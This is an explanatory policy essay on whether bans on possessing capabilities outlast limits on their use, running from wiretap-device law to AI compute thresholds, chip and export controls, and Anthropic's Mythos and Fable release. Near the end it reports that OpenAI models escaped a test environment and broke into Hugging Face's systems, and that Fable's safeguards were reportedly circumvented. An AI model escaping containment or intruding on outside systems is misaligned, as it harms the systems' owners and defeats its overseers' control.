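Bans on possessing surveillance tools have not clearly lasted longer than limits on using them. The oldest American ban, on devices for secret listening, has been law since 1968, but it exempts the government, and prosecutors rarely use it. Bans that did apply to agencies held best when the agency had to give up something large that it could not easily rebuild or borrow, such as a national database of telephone records.

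| Restriction | Start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US export limits on strong encryption | Cold War | Government lifted most of them in 2000 |
| Section 2512, on devices for secret interception | 1968 | Still law, with few prosecutions |
| Closure of Total Information Awareness | 2003 | Parts reportedly continued at another agency |
| End of the NSA's bulk telephone records | 2015 | A smaller replacement program closed in 2019 |
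| San Francisco's ban on facial recognition | 2019 | Police asked other agencies to run searches |
| New Orleans's ban on facial recognition | 2020 | City council loosened it in 2022 |
| British ban on AI tools for making child abuse images | Passed 2026 | Not yet in force in August 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | December 2026 | Too new to judge |

### Devices built for eavesdropping

Section 2512 of the Wiretap Act bans devices "primarily useful" for secret interception. It applies to anyone who knows, or has reason to know, that a device fits that description. The maximum sentence is five years.

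The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope of 18 U.S.C § 2512 Prohibitions* lists devices that Congress had in mind when it wrote the ban: a transmitter disguised as a martini olive, the "spike mike", and microphones hidden in wristwatches, cuff links, staplers and cigarette packs. Congress deliberately left out the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, even though these can also pick up a private conversation from a distance.

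Whether a device is banned depends on its design, whatever its owner does with it. In 1978 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a man named Schweihs, who had apparently built an amplifier to help him avoid the alarm system at a Wells Fargo office he was trying to burgle. Government witnesses agreed that it was basically an ordinary amplifier that would also work with a radio or a record player. The court read the law as allowing even a device built specially for wiretapping, unless its design made it primarily useful for that.

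Judges later disagreed about satellite television descramblers. In the late 1980s, people at a shop in Alabama modified descramblers so that customers could watch pay channels for free. In *United States v. Herring* (1991), a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit threw out their convictions because the modified boxes had the same design as legitimate ones and most scrambled satellite signals were legal to receive. Another appeals court had upheld a similar conviction a year earlier, reasoning that the interception was secret because the television companies did not know about it. In 1993 the full Eleventh Circuit overturned the panel's decision, and the convictions stood.

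The ban therefore came to cover more than Congress had discussed in 1968, whereas the Justice Department's reading of section 605 had narrowed the old wiretap ban. This is probably because the newer ban restricted private sellers, so prosecutors gained from reading it broadly, while the old one restricted the FBI, so a narrow reading suited the Department.

Section 2512 has never restricted the government in the same way. GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2512* exempts government employees and contractors acting in the normal course of their work, as well as telephone and internet companies. In 1997 Congress also let manufacturers advertise the devices to those buyers. Police still need a judge's order to plant a bug, but that requirement limits use, not possession. That the section has lasted 58 years is therefore only weak evidence that a police force or an intelligence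 agency would accept a ban on possessing something it wants.

### Phones and spyware apps

A modern phone has a microphone, a camera, a location receiver and a constant internet connection, so it can do everything the martini olive did and far more. Section 2512 doesn't cover phones, because secret interception is a tiny part of their usefulness. Someone who hides a recording phone in a colleague's office may break the ban on interception, but owning the phone is legal. So a ban on possession can also cover less as technology changes, because ordinary products gain the ability that lawmakers wanted to keep rare.

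The law is easier to apply to spyware apps, since many have little purpose except secret monitoring. Hammad Akbar, who ran a company in Lahore, sold an app called StealthGenie that recorded calls, copied messages and let the buyer listen to conversations within about fifteen feet of the phone. Its business plan targeted people who suspected a partner of cheating, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*. Agents arrested Akbar in Los Angeles in September 2014, and a judge let the FBI temporarily disable the app's website, which was hosted in Virginia. It was the first criminal case over the sale of a phone spyware app. Akbar pleaded guilty, and the court fined him $500,000 and made him give the source code to the government, VOA reported.

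The next conviction of a spyware seller came more than eleven years later. Federal investigators began looking at pcTattletale and more than 100 other websites in June 2021, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*. Bryan Fleming, pcTattletale's owner, had made little effort to hide its purpose and had filmed a YouTube video about using it to catch a dishonest spouse. An undercover agent paid $99.99 for a subscription that could monitor three devices. The company closed in 2024 after a data breach exposed more than 138,000 customers. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026, and in April a judge sentenced him to supervised release and a $5,000 fine, with no prison time, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

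Cases against buyers also appear to be rare. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) charged a California woman with possessing StealthGenie and two similar apps, but she was not a typical customer, because she had also intercepted police communications and pleaded guilty in state court to burglary and identity theft. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 2512*, a page from a Syracuse University project that counts federal cases, showed only two prosecutions under the section in the 2026 fiscal year as of July.

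The wording of the law is one reason for the small numbers. In *Spying Inc*, the legal scholar Danielle Citron (2015) argues that "primarily useful" covers too few spying devices to deter anyone. A seller can present the same app as a tool for parents or employers, and prosecutors have to show that the whole business exists to help customers commit a crime. Citron called that "a hard sell" (quoted in Stanford CIS, *Maker of StealthGenie, an app used for spying, is indicted in Virginia*). Many sellers are also abroad, where American authorities can't easily reach them. But the wording doesn't explain why so few of the brazen sellers have faced charges. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that the companies operate openly because the authorities have let them.

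Congress anticipated part of the problem with general-purpose devices. Section 2512 also bans advertising *any* device for use in secret interception, so a shop may sell an ordinary tape recorder but may not promote it as a way to bug a spouse. Such advertising is public and fairly easy to prove. The Register's *Can writing software be a crime?* (2005) applied both the design test and the advertising clause to LoverSpy, a program its seller promoted for spying on partners. The column also points out that the law does not distinguish between secretly monitoring someone else's computer and monitoring one's own.

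Regulators have sometimes relied on use rules even for spyware. When the Federal Trade Commission settled with the app maker Retina-X, the company agreed to get a written statement from each buyer that they would not use the app illegally. Citron welcomed the settlement but thought this part was weak. In Stanford CIS's *Stalkerware sees all, and US laws haven't stopped its spread*, she says the company should instead have had to promise, "We won't sell a product that's hidden". Her version is better because a buyer who plans to spy on a partner will readily sign a false statement, whereas anyone can install the app and see whether it hides itself.

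Galperin and a testing lab found 17 stalkerware products on the market in 2025, down from 20 in 2021. Criminal law probably had little to do with the decline. Hackers did more damage to pcTattletale than its prosecution did. Repeated attacks by hackers also preceded the closure of Retina-X in 2018.

### AI tools with one illegal purpose

Britain has applied the approach of section 2512 to AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" includes a program, a data file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years, as it is under section 2512.

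Making or possessing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, was already illegal in Britain, but possessing the models made to generate them was legal. Offenders make these models by further training an ordinary image model on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and they sell them to one another. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes one web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

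The drafters avoided some of the problems with section 2512. Under their test, a tool's legality depends on what someone made or adapted it for, so a model does not become legal because it can also draw landscapes. The government says the offence will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. Websites that unknowingly store an illegal model are not liable if they remove it promptly once they find out what it is. That gives the authorities a way to stop distribution without charging each user.

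The offence will cover less if offenders no longer need to adapt anything. A general image model that would produce abuse images on request, without further training, would fall outside it unless someone had made the model for that purpose. Prosecutors would then have to rely on the older law against the images themselves. A model on a private computer is also hard to detect. Another part of the same Act lets border officers make a suspect unlock a phone or laptop, but their scan detects only known abuse images, so it would miss a model.

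Britain's security services and its communications regulator have a defence when they possess these tools for their official work, as does anyone acting to prevent or investigate crime. Safety testers needed a similar protection, because a developer cannot check whether a model can produce abuse images without trying to make some. Ministers will be able to designate AI companies and charities as authorised testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. These exceptions are narrower than the one in section 2512, but they also exempt the state.

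Parliament passed the Act on 29 April 2026, but only some of it came into force in June, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes. In August, the government's legislation website still listed the offence as not in force.

Britain and the European Union have both concentrated on suppliers of tools that create fake nude images of people. Mondaq lists the acts covered by Britain's separate offence as making, adapting, supplying or offering such a tool, and the list doesn't include possession. The Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026. The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. It was added to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which generally concern selling a system in the EU, putting it into service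 or using it. The list doesn't include keeping a copy, and the Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The EU's ban falls mainly on companies, which can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for breaking it. The ban should work fairly well against apps that advertise openly and take card payments, but it will do little about someone who downloads a free model and runs it at home. The British offence on child abuse tools could, at least in theory, reach that person.

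### Two surveillance programs that Congress closed

Bans on private tools don't show whether a government will give up a capability of its own. Congress forced the US government to do so in 2003 and again in 2015, with different results.

DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, began Total Information Awareness in 2002 to find terrorist plots by searching for patterns across government and commercial records, including travel, purchase and medical data. The project alarmed members of both parties, as did its director, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser who had been at the center of the Iran-Contra scandal. In September 2003 Congress cut off the project's funding and closed the office that ran it.

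But the same law let some of the work continue. It exempted counterterrorism analysis tools described in a classified annex, provided the government used them abroad or only against foreigners. Congress had turned part of a ban on a capability into a restriction on its use. In 2006 the *National Journal* reported that several components had moved, under new code names, to a research unit at the NSA's headquarters. The single system that DARPA had publicly described was gone, and so was most of the scrutiny, but engineers who understood the parts kept developing them.

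The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to get a court order for a specific search term, such as a suspect's number. It could then obtain the records of that number's contacts and of those people's contacts. The Act thus removed the database that the NSA had searched in violation of its own rules in the years up to 2009.

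By ODNI's counts, the NSA still obtained about 151 million records in 2016, when it had 42 targets (people or groups), 534 million in 2017, when it had 40, and 434 million in 2018, when it had 11. These are counts of records, not people, and they include duplicates because two companies may each report the same call. Even so, following two steps of contacts from each target can quickly multiply the records collected, even when a judge approves each starting point.

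The replacement program failed for a technical reason. In 2018 the NSA found that telephone companies had been sending it some records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so in May it began deleting every call record it had obtained under the 2015 law. It stopped the program early in 2019. The Trump administration asked Congress to renew the power permanently, but Congress let it expire in March 2020. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

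The 2015 law is the most successful possession rule in the American record. The NSA gave up the database, and there is no public sign that it has rebuilt one from records it compelled companies to hand over. A secret replacement would be harder to hide than an improper search, because several telephone companies would have to send the agency data every day. The low value of the records probably helped too, since an agency will not fight very hard for a program that produces two useful leads in four years. That makes the law a fairly mild test of whether possession rules last.

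The companies also kept the capability. AT&T has long run a service, known as Hemisphere, that searches its own call records for police and federal investigators, with funding from the White House's drug policy office. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that the records went back to 1987. Investigators could request a search with an administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval. Moving a database out of the government restrains the government only as far as the new holder can refuse its requests.

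### Export controls on encryption

American export controls on encryption were meant to keep it from spreading abroad, so that the government could go on reading foreign messages. Unlike the other rules here, they restricted a tool that protects people from surveillance. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a license to export it.

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key, and the number of possible keys doubles with each extra bit. In the early 1990s, companies could fairly easily export software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in about eight days by trying keys on some 120 workstations and a few larger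 machines.

The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and then dropped the case. The controls did not cover printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book that anyone overseas could scan. By 1999 a survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

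The government moved civilian encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in January 2000. American software companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. A federal appeals court had held in 1999 that encryption source code was speech under the First Amendment, although it later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The strongest reason was that the controls no longer prevented much, because foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it elsewhere.

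The controls may still have given the intelligence agencies some extra time. Most people use their browser's default encryption, so weak defaults probably kept much ordinary traffic readable through the 1990s. But the controls also left a lasting weakness. In 2015, fifteen years after the government lifted most of the limits, researchers found that many web servers and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make them use one. This put Americans as well as foreigners at risk.

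Export controls on model weights would face the same problem, whereas recent US controls on AI chips apply to hardware.

### City bans on facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban facial recognition by its own departments. The ordinance covers obtaining, keeping, accessing or using the technology, as well as using information that comes from it. This made the city's own iPhones illegal, since they could unlock by recognizing a face. In December the city amended the ordinance to allow employees to have such devices.

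Police could still ask agencies not covered by the ban to run searches for them. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban. A police spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance, but the department had faced no consequences. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, made at least 13 such requests. These numbers are small for several years of policing, so the bans probably prevented routine use. But they come from the records that reporters obtained, and an informal request to a friend at another department may leave no record.

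New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, the city council loosened the ban to let police request searches of still images in cases such as murder and robbery. Police had to send these requests through trained examiners at a state center and report the searches to the council. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that, from early 2023, a private nonprofit called Project NOLA had used more than 200 cameras to look for wanted people in real time and sent alerts to officers' phones. The police did not own the cameras or the software. The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025 while the department reviewed whether they complied with the ordinance.

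The ban in New Orleans lasted about nineteen months before the council changed it. Virginia's legislature replaced a near-total ban for local police with rules on use after one year. Both bans lasted less time than most of the use restrictions on wiretapping, although city and state politics may explain some of the difference.

An alternative is to let police have the technology but restrict its use. Cavanaugh, in *Somebody's Tracking Me*, argues that courts should treat a search of stored facial recognition data as a Fourth Amendment search, even if the police collected the images lawfully. This rule would cover a request to another agency better than a ban on ownership does, because it applies to the search no matter who owns the system. It would not limit how many cameras a city installs.

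Rules on the use of facial recognition also have to be very detailed. Laperruque (2024) told Congress in *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* that reliability depends on lighting, resolution, camera angle and the system's settings. The FBI and many police departments set their systems to always return a list of possible matches, however poor. A sensible rule would have to cover image quality, editing and how officers may treat a match, and someone would have to update it as the software improved. A ban avoids that work, which is an advantage for a small city. But a city's ban binds only its own departments, and Laperruque notes that ten federal law enforcement entities have used Clearview AI, a large facial recognition company.

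### When someone steals the capability

The best argument for restricting possession is that limits on use bind only people who hold the capability lawfully. A spy or criminal who steals it will ignore the rules on warrants, audits and minimization.

In 1994, after the FBI warned that digital switching would make wiretaps impossible, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required American telephone companies to keep their networks open to police wiretaps. The act left the limits on using wiretaps unchanged, but the equipment for tapping any customer's line was now permanently inside the network.

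A case in Greece showed how dangerous such equipment could be. Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson switches whose software included wiretapping functions, although Vodafone had not bought the package that let its own staff operate them. In 2004 intruders secretly installed a program that turned the functions on and copied the calls of about 100 people to prepaid phones until March 2005. The targets included Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and senior military officers. The program hid its activity from the switches' records, and Vodafone found it only after the program interfered with text messages.

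A similar breach happened in the United States in 2024. Hackers known to researchers as Salt Typhoon, whom American officials linked to the Chinese government, broke into AT&T, Verizon and several other companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had gained access to systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had copied information about law enforcement requests made under court orders. That information could reveal which suspected spies the government was watching. The hackers also stole many customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics.

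Wiretap systems did not cause all of this damage. A telephone company has to route calls and keep billing records, so hackers who control its network can learn a lot even where no wiretap law exists. Police would find court-ordered taps much harder to carry out if networks had no wiretap systems. The Greek case is the stronger evidence because the intruders relied directly on functions that engineers had built for wiretapping.

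Stolen hacking tools have done damage on a larger scale. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. The next month, attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world, and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The NSA's internal rules on when the tool could be used applied only to its own staff, so they could not restrain the attackers.

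Governments can require better security instead of removing the capability, but they have to keep that rule in force too. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission responded to Salt Typhoon by ruling that the 1994 law obliges telephone companies to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November. Officials had also advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, which depend on strong encryption that the government once tried to keep from spreading.

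A ban on possessing something prevents its theft only if nobody still holds it. The 2015 law took bulk telephone records away from the NSA but left them with the phone companies. In July 2024, AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied about six months of call and text records for nearly all of its mobile customers from an outside company's cloud platform.

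## How do capability-based rules for AI work, and how quickly do they weaken?

Capability-based rules for AI limit who can train a powerful model, buy the chips to train it, or use it. They weaken quickly because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold every 15 months. A rule that covers the most capable models of one year can miss equally capable models two or three years later, although a temporary limit may still be worthwhile.

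### When a ban is worth its cost

Limits on capability block good uses along with bad ones, so Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that come later, after someone can see what a user did. Most criminal law works this way. For example, the police look for people who commit fraud rather than deciding who may own a telephone. Anderljung and Hazell make an exception when the harm would be very large, later measures would not work well enough, and the capability can be limited while sparing most good uses. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. Defending against a nuclear attack is hard and retaliating is dangerous, so governments try to stop others from getting the weapons at all.

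Chemical weapons are a harder case because software that finds toxins can run on a laptop, which limits on large-scale computing would not affect. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that searches for new drugs, and reversed the setting that made it avoid toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through a hosted service that screens the results, but they think controls on the companies that synthesize chemicals probably matter more.

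An invented example shows how to compare the two kinds of rule. Suppose a model for designing chemicals is worth $10 billion a year to its legitimate users. Without rules, there is a 5% chance each year that someone uses it in an attack that costs $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $50 billion a year. A use rule would cost legitimate users 5% of the model's value, and a ban would cost them all of it.

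| Rule | Value kept ($ billion a year) | Expected harm left | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Use rule that stops 90% of the harm | 9.5 | 5 | +4.5 |
| Use rule that stops 70% | 9.5 | 15 | −5.5 |
| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban that stops 80% | 0 | 10 | −10 |

A good use rule is better here than even a perfect ban, although the expected harm is five times the model's value. If attackers learn to get around the use rule, so that it stops only 70% of the harm, the perfect ban becomes the better choice. But bans are imperfect too, and one that stops 80% of the harm does worse than the weakened use rule, because honest users get none of the model's value while some attackers still get the model.

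### How compute thresholds work

Most legal definitions of a powerful model rely on the number of operations used to train it, partly because a developer can estimate this before training starts. Nobody can predict as reliably what the finished model will be able to do, such as whether it could hack into a bank. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

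Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10^25 operations. It must then test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite reaching this threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as risky, or change the threshold.

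The 2023 US executive order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training runs, safety tests and who held the weights. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

California's 2025 law, SB 53, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards for good answers, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer above the threshold that also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report on each new model above the threshold.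 But the law sets no standard for these documents, as an analysis for the California State Assembly points out. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this light approach on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise and that their disclosures give the government evidence for stricter laws later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California may be moving on to safety requirements. A press release of November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight".

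Since these thresholds only decide which developers have duties, their reach depends on whether dangerous models keep landing above the line.

### How quickly a threshold loses its grip

By late 2026, some of the best models were below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

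California's legislators had prepared for the opposite problem. They expected cheaper computing to push more and more models over the threshold, so they told the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. Anthropic itself probably remains covered. The law, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, and one commenter on LessWrong guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded it. But a capable model below the threshold needs no report of its own, and a company that kept all its models below it would have no duties under these rules.

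*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, the number of operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability would fall tenfold in log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Operations needed after three years for what once took 10^26 |
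|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The 2023 order would be about three years old now. At the middle rate, the government would have had to lower the order's threshold by a factor of about 200 to keep covering the same abilities.

The real decline may be slower for small developers. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new training methods help a lot in very large runs but hardly at all in small ones. In a hypothetical example from the paper, one method makes a run of 10^25 operations four times more efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times more efficient. An efficiency rate measured on the largest models therefore probably exaggerates how soon someone with a few chips could match them, though it is a better guide to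 what a well-funded competitor can do.

Lowering the threshold can also burden smaller developers. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations would do this and so help the richest developers, as reported in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Four days later Kaplan's disclosure made the gap look much smaller, at least for Anthropic. Sacks still has a point about smaller developers, because a threshold low enough to cover last year's best abilities will eventually cover universities and start-ups too.

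Some states have considered a spending test instead. A Michigan bill would cover a developer that had spent at least $100 million in a year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. This test would weaken slightly faster than a compute threshold because chips also get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year on one common estimate. The cost of a fixed ability would therefore fall by a factor of about 8.4 a year, or tenfold in 13 months.

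The EU can update its threshold more easily than California can, because the Commission can change it without a new law, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature. A yearly review followed by a bill could easily take longer than the 15 months in which the required computing falls tenfold.

### Measuring something closer to ability

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Unlike an operation count, the loss reflects improvements in training methods, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by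 training more efficiently.

Kaplan welcomed the idea of a limit on loss but sees drawbacks. Reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss would also tempt developers to do more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own risks.

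Kaplan prefers to combine tests of what the finished model can do, how well it can escape monitoring, and how much AI is contributing to the development of its successors. Outside evaluators would have access to the developers' internal work. These tests measure danger more directly than an operation count does, which should help a rule last. But most of them can't be run until there is a model to test, and by then someone can steal its weights. Regulators can apply an operation count before training begins.

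### Controls on chips

Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical and very hard to make. A handful of factories produce nearly all advanced chips, as Barnett notes, and those factories depend on a few suppliers of memory and machinery. Since October 2022, companies have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The Department sets performance limits, the exporter compares its chip with them, and officials decide whether to allow the sale.

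Manufacturers can design around a performance limit. After the first rules, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that stayed within the limit by moving data between chips more slowly. The Commerce Department restricted those versions a year later, much faster than courts and Congress usually closed gaps in surveillance law. Smuggling is harder to stop, because smuggled chips leave few records. The controls also face commercial pressure at home. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, much more powerful than those the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

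In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule extending US export controls from chips to the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the rule sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies with easy access to chips, countries under arms embargoes with almost none, and all others with capped access. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect.

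Chip controls mostly delay a country's access to AI abilities. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power can reach a given ability about 15 months after the leader, provided it learns the same methods. With a hundredth, it would take about two and a half years. That delay could matter a great deal in a military competition, but the controls can't keep an ability out of a country permanently unless the gap in computing power keeps growing.

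### How a capability spreads after training

Barnett points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of one server with eight high-end chips. A government therefore has to watch some very large data centers before a model is trained, but afterwards it would have to watch every server that could hold a copy.

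Some developers publish their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, with its weights to follow by the end of the month. British and American government testers compared its hacking ability with that of the best closed models. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models averaged 20 successes. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

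These results understate how close Kimi K3 is to the closed models in practice. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The chip controls may have slowed Moonshot down, but nearly four years after they began, the company released an open model that can sometimes take over a weakly defended network by itself.

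The United States could restrict open weights at home, and the Trump administration considered a limit in the summer of 2026. Nvidia organized an open letter against the idea. According to Masnick (2026), OpenAI and Google signed days after it came out, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick argues that its preferred conditions would ban everything that makes open models good. A US limit on publishing could not bind Moonshot, and Americans could still get the files from abroad unless the government also policed downloads.

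Distillation spreads abilities even when the weights stay private. A developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly from its own reasoning model R1, to train much smaller open models, which became far better at mathematics. The same method works on a competitor's model if the competitor sells access to it. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that month that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its models' answers to build a rival, but this use restriction is difficult to enforce against a company abroad.

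Distillation also complicates compute thresholds. The AI Act's introductory text counts the computing a developer uses to generate training data toward the threshold. But a developer that trains on answers from another company's model may not know how much computing that model took, and its own training may fall far below the threshold.

Over a longer period, small developers may catch up simply because spending more brings smaller gains. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a published formula that relates a model's loss *L* to its training compute *C*:

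*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^−0.155

No amount of computing removes the 1.7. Ten times more computing cuts the rest by about 30%, so each tenfold increase brings a smaller improvement than the one before. If each year chips improve by a factor of 1.4, methods improve by a factor of 2.8, and the leaders increase their spending by a factor of about 3.6, the leaders' advantage over someone on a fixed budget grows for a little over three years and then shrinks.

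However, the formula describes text prediction, and the Sonnet figures show that models with the same loss can differ considerably in ability. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their result holds for reinforcement learning, where models can go beyond imitating people. But for misuse, the gap between large and small developers matters less than what the small ones can do, because a model that can design a dangerous virus is no less dangerous when a better one exists.

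### Mythos and Fable

A developer can also restrict its own model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

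So the public waited about two months. Epoch AI (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If the seven-month estimate is right, Anthropic alone could have kept the ability scarce until about November, when other developers would have caught up. But others were close behind by July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

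Two months of early access for the right organizations could still do considerable good. A few companies maintain the main browsers and operating systems, and one repair can protect a billion users if they install it. But Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organizations can fix them. The AI-run attacks observed so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which early access to Mythos would do little to correct. The delay probably had a modest benefit, which is hard to measure because prevented attacks can't be observed.

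On 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide either Mythos or Fable to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Reports suggested that someone had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

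This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. The order worked in that access stopped within days, which no government could achieve with published weights. But although it was written to target foreigners, it also cut off Americans, which made it much broader in practice.

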